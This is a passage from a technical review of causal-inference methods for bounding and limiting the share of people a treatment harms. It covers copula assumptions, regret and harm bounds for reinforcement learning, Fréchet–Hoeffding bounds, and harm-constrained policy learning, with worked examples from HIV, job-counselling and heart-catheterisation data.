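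Assuming the wrong correlation creates an error that more data cannot remove. If the true harm rate is 20% and the chosen copula implies 4%, ε cannot fall below 0.16. When ρ is fixed, estimates that stabilise as the sample grows may therefore be converging to the wrong value.

### The regret bound

Under all of these conditions except the last, the regret of the learned policy is at most

4ε√d / (λ0(1 − γ)²) + 2CdMκ log n / (λ0(1 − γ)³√n) + 2γ^K(M + β) / (1 − γ)²

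with probability at least 1 − n^(−κ) − d·exp(−nλ0/8) over the possible data sets. Here regret means the shortfall in the total penalised outcome, C is an unspecified constant, and a larger κ makes the bound safer but looser.

The first term comes from errors in the estimated harm rates. The second comes from chance in the regressions and shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The third is left over from the initial guess and shrinks with each round of the algorithm. Li and colleagues derive the bound by adding up the errors of a single regression over the K rounds, which limits the error in Q. They then multiply this limit by 2/(1 − γ), because choosing the action with the highest estimated value can reduce the value achieved by up to twice the error in Q at every later step.

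At γ = 0.9, which Li and colleagues use in their experiments, the powers of 1/(1 − γ) are large, and the first term becomes 400ε√d/λ0. With features scaled to lie between −1 and 1, λ0 is at most 1, so an error of one percentage point in the harm rate adds at least 4 to the bound. The third term would still be about M + β after 50 rounds and would take around 100 rounds to become negligible.

The first term should also contain a factor of β, which the published theorem omits. Any error in the harm rate is multiplied by β in the penalised outcome, so at β = 5 the term should be five times as large as published. A stronger penalty therefore makes the method more sensitive to errors in the harm rate.

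### From regret to harm

A small regret does not guarantee that the learned policy does little extra harm. In the four-patient example with β = 0.52, the penalised value of medication at the second step is only 0.01 points per patient higher than that of surgery. A policy that chooses surgery at that step therefore has only a slightly lower penalised value, but it harms two of the four patients, while the best policy harms nobody.

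The margin condition limits how often such near-ties occur. Let Δ(x) be the action gap, the difference in Q between the best and second-best actions in state x. The condition requires constants c and m such that, for every t > 0,

P(0 < Δ(x) ≤ t) ≤ c·t^m.

A larger m means fewer near-ties. Hu and colleagues show that m = 1 if Q is linear in features whose distribution has a bounded density. The gap then changes at a constant rate as it crosses zero, so the share of states within t of a tie is roughly proportional to t. If there are finitely many states, every non-zero gap is at least some positive amount, so m is infinite.

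To bound the excess harm, let p be the share of visited states in which the learned policy departs from the best penalised one. Each departure in a state x incurs a loss of at least Δ(x). By the performance difference lemma, the average loss over visited states, g, equals (1 − γ) times the regret. We then split the states by whether Δ(x) exceeds some threshold t.

- Where the gap is at most t, the learned policy may choose wrongly every time. The margin condition limits the share of such states to c·t^m.
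- Where the gap is above t, every wrong choice costs more than t. Since the average cost is g, wrong choices in these states can make up a share of at most g/t. This is Markov's inequality, by which at most a tenth of people can earn more than ten times the average income.

Together,

p ≤ c·t^m + g/t.

A smaller t reduces the first part and increases the second. Li and colleagues set t^m equal to g/t, so that t = g^(1/(m+1)), and obtain

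p ≤ (c + 1)·g^(m/(m+1)).

Multiplying by 2/(1 − γ), their allowance for the effect of departures on total discounted harm, gives the final bound:

excess harm ≤ (2/(1 − γ))·(c + 1)·((1 − γ) × regret)^(m/(m+1)).

In the simplest case, with γ = 0, c = 1 and m = 1, the bound is four times the square root of the regret. A regret of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.4, so the learned policy's harm rate could be up to 40 percentage points above that of the best penalised policy. A bound of 0.02 would need a regret of 0.000025, 400 times smaller. If regret shrinks like 1/√n, that takes 160,000 times as many records.

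The same assumptions allow a more direct argument. Farahmand (2011) observes in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* that if the estimated values of two actions are each within e of the truth, the estimates can rank the actions wrongly only when the gap is at most 2e. The margin condition then gives p ≤ c(2e)^m. At γ = 0, Li and colleagues' regret of 0.01 is derived from a value error of e = 0.005, so p is at most 0.01. With their factor of 2, the excess harm is at most 0.02 instead of 0.4.

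The longer route gives a much weaker bound because it starts from a regret bound that ignores the margin condition. Hu and colleagues prove that, when m = 1 and errors in Q shrink like 1/√n, average regret shrinks like 1/n. In a simulation with up to 512 records, they estimated that it shrank like n^(−0.96). Li and colleagues instead take the square root of a regret bound that shrinks like 1/√n, so their harm bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), apart from logarithms and the error in the harm estimates.

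Li and colleagues also do not specify which states the probability in the margin condition covers, but their proof applies it to the states that the learned policy visits. Nobody knows these states in advance, and they may differ from those in the records. Hu and colleagues address this by requiring the condition to hold for the states that any learnable policy would visit. Farahmand requires it only for the states that the best policy visits, and separately limits how much the states visited by other policies can differ from these.

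The proof also doesn't cover exact ties. Choosing either of two tied actions adds no regret, so analyses of average outcomes can ignore ties, but two actions with the same penalised value can have very different harm rates. In the four-patient example, surgery and medication tie at the second step when β = 0.5, yet one harms half of the patients and the other harms none.

The factor 2/(1 − γ) is too small when γ is large. A wrong action can harm someone at once and also lead to states where later harm is more common. Allowing for both gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The difference does not matter at γ = 0, but at γ = 0.9 the factor should be 100, not 20.

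Even a corrected bound would not keep harm below a limit that the decision maker chooses. Li and colleagues call the harm rate "well-controlled", meaning that it stays close to the harm rate of the best penalised policy, which may itself harm many people. In the 80/20 group, treatment has an average effect of 0.6 and a harm rate of 0.2, so the best penalised policy treats everyone unless β exceeds 3. A learned policy that also treated everyone would harm one person in five but have no excess harm. If the analyst assumed independent outcomes and estimated the harm rate at 4%, β would have to exceed 15 before the policy stopped treating. For decisions over many steps, the theorem compares discounted sums of harm rates, which can exceed 1.

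### Simulations

Li and colleagues test the method on two simulated problems, one linear and one non-linear, each with 1,000 people, 20 steps and 100 repetitions. The main-text captions give penalties of 0.5 and 1.0 for the headline comparisons, but these do not match the detailed results in the supplement. The table below follows the supplement. "Harm" here means the average size of the loss, not a harm rate.

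| Problem | Penalty β | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| | 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| | 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| | 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| | 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| | 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Non-linear | none | 3.780 | 0.096 |
| | 0.6 | 3.741 | 0.067 |
| | 0.7 | 3.572 | 0.048 |
| | 0.8 | 3.425 | 0.038 |
| | 0.9 | 3.380 | 0.035 |

A small penalty reduces harm much more than it reduces the outcome. In the linear problem, β = 0.1 cuts harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. In the non-linear problem, β = 0.6 cuts harm by 30% and the outcome by 1%.

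In the linear problem, raising the penalty above β = 0.5 worsens the outcome without reducing harm further. At β = 0.7 the outcome is below the 1.548 from choosing actions at random, and at β = 0.9 it is also below the 1.249 of the policy that generated the data. If the algorithm finds the best penalised policy, a larger penalty should worsen the average outcome only when it also reduces the harm rate. Either the harm rate fell while the average loss did not, or the algorithm failed to find the best policy. The problem may also lie in the measure of harm. Its published formula compares Y(1) with Y(0) at every step, whether or not the policy treats, so a policy that never treated anyone could still score above zero.

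The simulations do not test the copula assumption. Both problems add the same random noise to a person's outcome with and without treatment, so the state fully determines the difference between the two outcomes, and the analysis correctly sets ρ to 1. In the linear problem, the difference is −0.6 times the state, so treatment harms everyone in a positive state and nobody in a negative one. Comparing average outcomes within each state of an ordinary trial could reveal this. The penalty in these simulations discourages treatments that lower the present outcome to reach a better state later, which is a real trade-off but does not involve a hidden coupling.

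The experiments also use a small neural network instead of the linear class assumed in the theorems, so the regret and harm bounds do not directly apply.

### The HIV study

The medical application uses data from *The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022), a set of artificial records for testing reinforcement learning. The data cover 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. Kuo and colleagues generated the records with two neural networks, one producing them and the other trained to distinguish them from real patient records in the EuResist database of HIV treatment. The results can therefore show how the method behaves on realistic data, but they are not evidence about which drugs are safer for actual patients.

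Li and colleagues reduce the treatments to four actions by splitting the base drug combinations into two groups and a class of additional drugs, the NNRTIs, into two more. One of the four is the reference action. They learn policies for three correlations and three penalties. Without a penalty, the learned policy has an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. The table gives the outcome and harm rate of each penalised policy.

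| Correlation ρ | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.324 / 0.122 | 5.112 / 0.081 | 5.095 / 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 5.317 / 0.126 | 5.085 / 0.109 | 4.901 / 0.065 |
| 1 | 5.701 / 0.130 | 5.246 / 0.113 | 5.066 / 0.077 |

At a correlation of 0 and β = 5, the harm rate falls 70%, from 0.268 to 0.081, and the outcome falls 16%, from 6.063 to 5.112. Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable, which seems generous, although every penalised policy scores well above the 3.345 of the treatments in the records.

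The recorded treatments do slightly worse than a random choice among the four actions, which scores 3.360, and have a higher harm rate (0.383 against 0.339). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that past treatment strategies could be much better. It could also mean that the simplified data leave out information that doctors had. If the numerical codes follow the order in which Kuo and colleagues list the drugs, one of the two NNRTI groups combines patients on rilpivirine with patients who took no drug of that class, and covers about 90% of the records. Kuo and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may recommend unsafe treatments if the data omit something that influenced doctors' decisions.

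The estimates also leave out part of a policy's effect. Li and colleagues average over the records in which a patient got the action that the policy would have chosen, giving more weight to rarely used actions. This estimates how the policy would do in the states that patients reached under their recorded treatment, but not in the states that the policy itself would lead to. Accounting for those later states is the main reason to use reinforcement learning.

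The assumption that outcomes are normally distributed is doubtful here. The outcome combines the amount of virus in the blood with a count of immune cells. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* uses a later version of the function, which adds five points when the virus is undetectable and otherwise subtracts 0.7 times the logarithm of the viral load. If the study's version has a similar jump, outcomes for patients near the detection threshold will tend to fall into two clusters, and the harm formula will not describe them well.

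The comparison across correlations is also hard to interpret. The harm rates of the unpenalised, random and recorded policies are identical to three decimals at all three values of ρ. These policies do not depend on ρ, but the formula for their harm does, so the figures should normally change. Perhaps Li and colleagues measured the harm of these policies at one fixed correlation. If so, and if they measured the penalised policies at the correlation used in training, at least two of the three rows compare harm rates computed at different correlations. In either case, the harm rates come from the same kind of formula that the method uses for learning, not from observed harm.

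All three correlations are zero or positive, so the study does not show how much harm these policies might do if patients who respond best to the reference drugs tend to respond worst to the alternatives.

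## Bounding the harm rate when only one outcome per person is seen

An analyst who does not want to assume a coupling can instead find every harm rate consistent with the data. Kallus introduces the idea with an A/B test, in which an online platform shows each user one of two versions of a page at random. Suppose that half of the users click under version A and half click under version B. Switching from A to B may affect nobody, which gives a harm rate of zero. It may also stop everyone who would have clicked under A from clicking and make everyone else click, which gives a harm rate of 50%. Every rate in between fits the test results equally well.

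### The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

For yes/no outcomes, both ends of the range follow from counting. Anyone whom treatment harms does well without it, so h(x) cannot exceed μ0(x). The same person does badly with treatment, so h(x) cannot exceed 1 − μ1(x) either. At the other end, the average effect equals the benefit rate minus the harm rate, and the benefit rate cannot be negative, so h(x) is at least μ0(x) − μ1(x). Together,

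max{μ0(x) − μ1(x), 0} ≤ h(x) ≤ min{μ0(x), 1 − μ1(x)}.

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The upper one is the worst-case harm rate, h̄(x).

Take a group in which 40% of people do well without treatment and 60% do well with it. The harm rate then lies between 0 and 40%. Three populations that fit these figures are:

| Coupling | Treatment helps | Treatment harms | Good outcome either way | Bad outcome either way |
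|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Independent outcomes | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| Worst case | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The bounds are sharp, which means that each one is the harm rate of some population consistent with the data. No analysis of the same data could narrow the range without a further assumption.

The lower bound is zero whenever the average effect is positive, so it is uninformative for most treatments anyone would consider. The upper bound can overstate harm. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that the harm rate reaches it only if nobody does well either way or nobody does badly either way. At the upper bound in the example, neither type exists and treatment reverses everyone's outcome. They also show that the worst-case harm rate is at most (1 − τ(x))/2, a limit that falls as the average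 effect rises. With an average effect of 0.2 the limit is 40%, which the example reaches.

### How covariates tighten the range

Suppose the group consists of two equal halves, and the covariates show who belongs to which.

| | Good outcome without treatment | Good outcome with treatment | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 10% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Half B | 70% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
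| Everyone, using the covariates | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Everyone, ignoring them | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Averaging the bounds of the two halves gives a range of 10% to 30%. The lower bound rises because treatment has a negative average effect in half B, which the overall average does not show. The upper bound falls because a different limit applies in each half. In half A, few people do well without treatment, so treatment can harm only a few. In half B, the tighter limit is the share of people who do badly with treatment. If the average effect had the same sign in both halves and the same limit applied in both, the covariates would not tighten the range.

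Liang and Wu prove that four groups are enough if the analyst sorts people by which of μ0(x), 1 − μ0(x), μ1(x) and 1 − μ1(x) is largest. This sorting separates positive from negative average effects and shows which upper limit applies, but it requires good estimates of μ0(x) and μ1(x).

Covariates narrow the range of possible harm rates more when they predict outcomes better. In a simulation by Kallus with seven covariates, the range is 0 to 50% when they predict nothing and shrinks towards a single value, 25%, as they become more predictive.

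### Estimating the bounds

The most direct way to estimate the worst-case harm rate is to fit models of μ0(x) and μ1(x), take the smaller of μ̂0(x) and 1 − μ̂1(x) for each person (a hat marks an estimate), and average the results. Errors in the models carry over directly to this average. The errors of flexible machine learning methods often shrink more slowly than 1/√n, in which case an interval that allows only for ordinary sampling error will be too narrow.

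Kallus splits the problem in two. The analyst first predicts which of the two limits is smaller for each person, then estimates the average of the chosen limits. Where μ0(x) is smaller, a person's contribution to the average is

μ̂0(x) + (1 − A)(Y − μ̂0(x)) / (1 − e(x)),

where A is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, Y is the observed outcome, and e(x) is the propensity score. A matching expression applies where 1 − μ1(x) is smaller.

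The second term removes the bias of the first. Suppose a coin toss decided who got the treatment, and the model's predictions are five points too high. Untreated people's outcomes are then five points below their predictions on average. These people make up half the sample, and dividing by 1 − e(x) = 1/2 doubles each shortfall, so the second term averages minus five points over the whole sample and cancels the error.

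Kallus also divides the data into several parts, five in the simulation, and predicts outcomes in each part with models fitted to the other parts. This keeps a person's own outcome from influencing the model that predicts it. The estimate is the average of all the contributions, and their spread gives a standard 95% confidence interval.

Two small sources of model error remain. The first is the product of the errors in the propensity score and the outcome models. The second is choosing the wrong limit for some people, which happens mostly where the two limits are nearly equal and the mistake has little effect. Under a margin condition with m = 1, this second error shrinks like the square of the prediction error. With 10,000 records, prediction errors of around 0.1 would therefore contribute an error of about 0.01, similar in size to the sampling error.

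If the models are wrong in a way that more data will not fix, the estimated range becomes too wide rather than too narrow. Such errors can lead the analyst to average the larger of μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x) instead of the smaller. In half B, this would give 70% instead of 50% and raise the overall worst case from 30% to 40%. The same kind of mistake pushes the lower bound down. Kallus calls this property "double validity" and proves that it holds if the analyst estimates either the propensity score or the outcome means accurately. A trial satisfies this condition automatically because its designers set the propensity score.

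Sampling error can still move either end of the range in the wrong direction, so Kallus adds confidence intervals. The method also does not protect against unmeasured confounding in observational records, or against a sample that differs from the population of interest. Kallus notes that reweighting can correct for such a sample only if the covariates explain the difference.

### Job counselling in France

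Kallus applied the method to a large French experiment that Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014) report in *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*. The experiment compared the standard service for unemployed people with intensive counselling from either the public employment service or private firms. In a 2012 version of the paper, counselling raised the rate at which people left unemployment for work by 15% to 35%, and the public programme had about twice the effect of the private one. In the 2014 version, the public programme's effect was about twice as large per participant, but more people enrolled in the private programme, so the effects of being assigned to the two programmes did not differ significantly.

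Kallus counted a job within six months as a good outcome. Moving from private to public counselling has a slightly positive average effect, so a government might make the change, especially if it saved money. The lower bound on the harm rate is zero without covariates, but with covariates both the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval are above zero, so the change would prevent some people from finding a job within six months. The same holds for moving from the standard service to either kind of counselling.

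For all six possible changes between the three services, the upper bounds on the harm rate lie between roughly 22% and 26%, and covariates reduce them only a little. None of the lower bounds is above about 6%. The experiment thus shows that some harm would occur, but not whether it would affect a few percent of people or nearly a quarter.

The lower bound adds up the average losses of only those groups in which the average effect is negative, so all the evidence of harm comes from them. Kallus recommends starting the search for the people harmed in these groups, although no method can identify the individuals.

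### Assumptions that narrow the range

The strongest assumption is monotonicity, under which treatment harms nobody and the benefit rate equals the average effect, 20% in the 40/60 example. A negative average effect in any group refutes monotonicity, and data from the counselling experiment refute it for all three changes just described. However, no pattern of positive average effects can confirm it. Monotonicity also can't be used to estimate how many people a treatment harms, because it assumes that the number is zero.

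A weaker assumption is conditional independence, which means that a person's two outcomes are unrelated given the covariates. The harm rate is then μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)), or 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% in the example. Wu, Jiang and Luo note that the assumption fails if an unrecorded aspect of health affects both outcomes, and is more believable when the covariates describe patients' health in detail.

The harm rate calculated under independence also depends on which covariates the analyst has. In the two halves above, assuming independence within each half gives harm rates of 3% in A and 35% in B, or 19% overall. Assuming independence without using the covariates gives 16%. These two overall rates cannot both be right. If outcomes are independent within each half, they are negatively correlated in the group as a whole, because half B does better than A without treatment and worse with it.

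Wu, Ding and colleagues propose a more flexible approach, which limits the correlation between the two outcomes instead of fixing it. A share μ0(x) − h(x) of people do well either way, so the covariance of the two outcomes is

μ0(x) − h(x) − μ0(x)μ1(x) = μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)) − h(x).

Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation ρ(x), and rearranging gives

h(x) = μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)) − ρ(x)√(μ0(x)(1 − μ0(x))μ1(x)(1 − μ1(x))).

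The harm rate is therefore a straight line in ρ. In the 40/60 example it is 0.16 − 0.24ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0% |

The correlation ρ between the yes/no outcomes cannot exceed 0.67 here, because a higher value would make the harm rate negative. A copula model instead uses the correlation between hidden health scores, and that correlation can take any value from −1 to 1.

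A lower limit on ρ sets an upper limit on harm. If an analyst is sure only that ρ is not negative, the worst-case harm rate falls from 40% to 16%. It falls to 13.6% if the analyst is sure that ρ is at least 0.1, the limit Wu, Jiang and Luo use in their simulations.

An upper limit on ρ gives a lower limit on the harm rate. In the example, if ρ is at most 0.5, treatment must harm at least 4% of people, even though its average effect is positive. Wu, Ding and colleagues show that, when the average effect is positive, treatment harms nobody only if ρ equals one divided by the square root of the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a good outcome with and without treatment. The odds ratio in the example is 2.25, so ρ would have to be 0.67. For a treatment so weak that its odds ratio is 1.01, ρ would have to be 0.995, so the treatment must harm some people unless the two outcomes agree for almost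 everyone.

The medical application is right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the pulmonary artery. The records cover 5,735 intensive care patients at five American medical centres, of whom 2,184 had the procedure within a day of admission. After adjustment for 72 covariates, the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.5 percentage points. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds put the harm rate between 7.4% and 29%. Ruling out negative correlations lowers the upper bound to 20.7%. The lower bound exceeds 5.5% because the procedure seems to help some groups of patients, which offsets part of the harm in the average.

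All of these figures assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, a problem that no assumption about ρ could correct.

### Is a positive correlation plausible?

The argument for ruling out negative correlations between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment is that general health affects both. A robust patient is more likely than a frail one to survive in either case, and because records never describe health completely, patients with the same records can still differ in robustness. Wu, Ding and colleagues therefore call a positive correlation a mild assumption, at least in medicine.

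The resulting correlation may be small, however. In one of their examples, an unrecorded factor divides patients into two equal groups. Without treatment, 50% of the frail patients and 88% of the robust ones do well, and with treatment, 73% and 95% do. Even this large difference in health produces a correlation of only about 0.13. The harm rate is about 9%, compared with an upper bound of 10.9% if ρ is at least zero and 15.8% with no assumption. General health thus gives some reason to assume that ρ is at least zero, but much less reason to assume a higher minimum such as 0.5.

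Some treatments may also produce a negative correlation. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, which is not in the records. Patients whose pressure is too high may do badly without the drug and well with it, while those whose pressure is already low may do the reverse. If differences in blood pressure matter more than differences in general health, the correlation will be negative. It is about −0.5 for the men in Mueller and Pearl's deliberately extreme example. On a website, keen users may click whichever version they see, which raises the correlation, but people who like the old layout may dislike the new one for the same reason, which lowers it.

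A standard trial cannot determine the harm rate because it does not reveal the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. Combining several experiments sometimes can, but only under additional assumptions.

Wrongly ruling out negative correlations can hide much of the harm, as in the 80/20 group. In the 40/60 example, the true rate could be as high as 40% when the reported limit is 16%. The simulations by Wu, Ding and colleagues do not test this risk, because a shared hidden factor makes the correlation positive in all of them. The 40% limit holds whatever the value of ρ, but the 16% limit depends on the medical judgement that ρ is not negative.

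### Outcomes that are not yes/no

When outcomes have degrees, the same kind of counting works with a threshold. Choose any value y. People who would score at least y with treatment and at most y without it are not harmed. If these two conditions hold for shares S1 and S0 of the population, at least S1 + S0 − 1 of all people must meet both, so the harm rate is at most 2 − S1 − S0. Kallus proves that trying every threshold and keeping the lowest result gives the sharp upper bound,

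h(x) ≤ 1 + inf_y [P(Y(1) < y | X = x) − P(Y(0) ≤ y | X = x)],

where inf_y denotes the lowest value over all thresholds. The sharp lower bound is the highest value of the expression in square brackets.

In the earlier example of ten hospital patients, six stay five days or fewer with treatment, and six stay five days or more without it. Since there are only ten patients, at least two belong to both groups, and treatment does not lengthen their stay. Treatment can therefore harm at most eight of the ten, and it harms exactly eight under coupling B.

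Kallus's estimator covers only yes/no outcomes. Extending it to other outcomes would require learning the best threshold for each set of covariates, although a poorly chosen threshold would still give a valid but wider range.

Limits on the correlation ρ are also less useful for graded outcomes. With yes/no outcomes, ρ and the two means determine the coupling, but graded outcomes with the same correlation can have different harm rates. An analyst who also assumes that the outcomes are jointly normal gets an exact harm rate for each ρ, as in the copula method of Li and colleagues. Wu, Ding and colleagues leave open how to find sharp bounds from a range for ρ alone.

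A correlation does help to limit the size of losses. In *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), Kallus studies the average effect among the worst-affected share of people, such as the bottom fifth. Average effects within covariate groups don't limit how bad this figure could be, because large gains could offset losses of any size in the same group. But the correlation and the two standard deviations determine the variance of the individual effects, which limits how much a fifth of people can lose.

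For example, suppose a treatment raises the mean outcome by one point, and outcomes have a standard deviation of two points with and without it. If the correlation ρ between a person's two outcomes is 0.5, the individual effects also have a standard deviation of two points, and the worst-affected fifth lose at most three points on average. If ρ is zero, their average loss could be as high as 4.7 points. These limits hold whatever the shape of the outcome distributions. If the outcomes were jointly normal and ρ were 0.5, the average loss in that fifth would be 1.8 points.

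## Choosing whom to treat under a limit on worst-case harm

The worst-case harm rate h̄(x) depends only on the mean outcomes with and without treatment, so a decision maker can estimate it and use it to choose a policy. The task is to maximise the average outcome while keeping worst-case harm within the harm limit α:

maximise E[Y(π(X))] subject to E[π(X) h̄(X)] ≤ α.

The true harm rate h(x) is never above h̄(x). A policy that meets this constraint therefore keeps H(π) within the limit, whatever the coupling.

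### Ranking people by effect per unit of harm

Treating people with covariates x raises the average outcome in proportion to τ(x) and uses up the limit in proportion to h̄(x). The problem resembles packing a knapsack with goods that one can cut into pieces. To carry the most value, we pack the goods with the highest value per kilo first. Here the decision maker treats people in descending order of

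τ(x) / h̄(x)

until the limit runs out. People with a positive effect and no worst-case harm come first, and people without a positive effect never get the treatment. If the limit runs out partway through a group with the same ratio, a lottery within the group fills the remaining places.

Scauda and colleagues trace this solution to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which finds the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms. The proof is short. Let β be the ratio at which the limit runs out, π* the policy just described, and π any other policy within the limit. Since π* treats everyone for whom τ(x) − βh̄(x) is positive and nobody for whom it is negative, no policy has a higher average of π(X)(τ(X) − βh̄(X)). It follows that

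E[π*(X)τ(X)] − E[π(X)τ(X)] ≥ β(E[π*(X)h̄(X)] − E[π(X)h̄(X)]) ≥ 0.

The last step holds because π* uses the whole limit and π cannot use more.

The proof also shows that a harm limit and a harm penalty lead to the same policy. Under the penalty, the decision maker subtracts β times the worst-case harm from each person's average effect and treats those for whom the result is positive. This gives the same ranking and cutoff as the limit. The decision maker sets the limit α, which determines β. If treating everyone with a positive average effect stays within the limit, β is zero.

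Consider three groups of equal size and a limit of 5% of the whole population.

| Group | Good outcome without treatment | Good outcome with treatment | Average effect | Worst-case harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 75% | 95% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 |
| C | 30% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

Group B is treated first. Treating all of it uses 1.7 of the five percentage points of worst-case harm allowed, and the remaining 3.3 are enough to treat half of group A. This raises the average outcome by 0.133. Ranking by effect alone would put group A first and reach the limit after treating three quarters of it, which would raise the average outcome by 0.100. Treating everyone would raise it by 0.267, but the worst-case harm rate would be 18.3%.

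The decision maker reaches the limit partway through group A, so β is 2. β also measures how much the average outcome would improve if the limit were relaxed slightly. Raising α by one percentage point would let the decision maker treat more of A and add two points to the average outcome.

| Harm limit α | Penalty β | Group at the cutoff | Gain at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.7% | 4 | B | 0.067 |
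| 1.7% to 8.3% | 2 | A | 0.200 |
| 8.3% to 18.3% | 0.67 | C | 0.267 |
| Above 18.3% | 0 | none | 0.267 |

The same ranking solves the reverse problem of minimising harm subject to a minimum average outcome, which Wu and colleagues suggest for very cautious decision makers. Here, gaining at least 0.2 would mean treating all of A and B and accepting a worst-case harm rate of 8.3%.

### Learning the rule from data

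Wu and colleagues derive the ranking for yes/no outcomes and learn it by putting estimates in place of the unknown quantities:

1. Split the data into several parts.
2. For each part, fit models of the average effect and the harm rate to the other parts, and use them to predict both for the people in this one.
3. Try different values of β until the estimated harm rate of the resulting policy equals α.
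4. Treat everyone whose estimated effect is more than β times their estimated harm.

For new people, the analyst fits the models to all the data and chooses β again using the new people's covariates. This choice doesn't require their outcomes. The method works with any formula for harm. Wu and colleagues use the harm rate under conditional independence, the worst-case rate h̄(x), and the upper bound that follows from a minimum correlation between the two outcomes.

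Their rule does not use a lottery, so it needs a β at which the harm rate equals α exactly. No such β exists in the three-group example, where the rule would treat either B alone, with a worst-case harm rate of 1.7%, or both A and B, with a worst-case harm rate of 8.3%. Their theorems exclude such jumps by assuming that harm changes smoothly with β and that people do not bunch at the cutoff. The second assumption is a margin condition with m = 1.

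Under these assumptions, if the estimates of effect and harm become accurate for all covariate values, the share of people whom the learned rule treats differently from the best rule shrinks to zero. The penalised value of a rule π is the average of π(X)(τ(X) − βh(X)). The learned rule's loss in this value shrinks faster and is of order e² or 1/N, whichever is larger, where e is the largest error in the estimates.

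Neither result shows how far the learned rule's harm rate might exceed the limit with a given number of records. Policies with the same penalised value can also differ in harm. In the three-group example, treating all of A instead of half would raise worst-case harm from 5% to 8.3% without changing the penalised value.

Estimation error also tends to raise harm. Where h̄(x) equals μ0(x), an estimate of μ0(x) that is too low makes the effect look larger and the harm smaller. Where h̄(x) equals 1 − μ1(x), an estimate of μ1(x) that is too high does the same. Both errors move people up the ranking, so those selected will tend to have more worst-case harm than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average for the population. Actual harm may still be within the limit if the coupling produces less harm than the worst case, but the theorems do not guarantee this.

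Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, earlier proposed maximising the average outcome subject to an upper bound on the share of people a policy harms. Their estimate of the bound approaches its target as the data grow and is approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can attach a margin of error. They also prove that the learned policy's average outcome approaches the best achievable, both for policies with a fixed formula and for more flexible ones. These results describe what happens as the data grow and do not give the probability that a policy learned from, say, 1,000 records will break the limit.

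### What the limit cost in a simulation and in hospital records

Wu and colleagues run 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 people and three covariates. A rule based on the average effect alone harms about 15% of people, and 56% have a good outcome. Rules with a 5% limit on harm bring it down to about 5%, and 52% have a good outcome. The rule that assumes a correlation of at least 0.1 slightly exceeds the limit when the true correlation is zero, but performs best when a hidden factor makes the correlation positive.

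The limit removes about two thirds of the treatment's benefit along with two thirds of its harm. Half of the simulated people do well without any treatment, so the drop from 56% to 52%, which Wu and colleagues describe as a minor trade-off, reduces the benefit from about six percentage points to two. Treating a randomly chosen third of people would do about as well. The ranking achieves little here because the ratio of effect to harm is nearly the same for most of the simulated people, unlike in the three-group example.

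They also apply the method to the right heart catheterisation records. The rule based on average effects gives the procedure to 75% of patients. With a 5% limit, the rule that uses h̄(x), and a variant that caps its highest values, give it to between 38% and 40%, about the same share as the doctors. Both cautious rules have higher estimated survival and lower estimated harm than the doctors' choices, which have an estimated harm rate between 5.5% and 7.9%, depending on the assumed coupling. With a 2% limit, the cautious rules give the procedure to far fewer patients.

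The 75% figure is hard to reconcile with other work on the same records. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) estimates that the procedure raises 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average. If it improved the survival chances of 75% of patients, it would have to lower those of the other 25% by more than 18 points on average. Poorly fitting models or an outcome coded the wrong way round could produce the 75% figure. The estimates of survival and harm come from the same kind of fitted models as the rules, so they cannot reveal an error in those models.

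### Weighing harms more heavily than benefits

Instead of setting a limit, a decision maker could say how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Ben-Michael and colleagues start from such a judgement. A treatment gains u_g for each person it helps and loses u_l for each person it harms. If treatment itself costs nothing, the expected gain from treating people with covariates x is

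u_g·b(x) − u_l·h(x) = u_g·τ(x) − (u_l − u_g)·h(x),

because b(x) = τ(x) + h(x). Someone who knew the harm rate would therefore treat when τ(x) > βh(x), with

β = u_l/u_g − 1.

Counting a harm three times as heavily as a benefit gives β = 2, the penalty that a 5% limit implies in the three-group example. The May 2025 version of Wu and colleagues' paper gives a different conversion, which applies only if benefits weigh more than harms. Substituting b(x) = τ(x) + h(x), as above, shows that this conversion is wrong.

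Because h(x) is unknown, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy that minimizes the largest possible loss relative to a benchmark policy. When harms count more than benefits and treatment is free, their results simplify to three rules.

| Benchmark | Treat when |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | τ(x) > βh̄(x) |
| Treat everybody | τ(x) > 0 |
| The best choice for someone who knew h(x) | τ(x) > βh̄(x)/2 |

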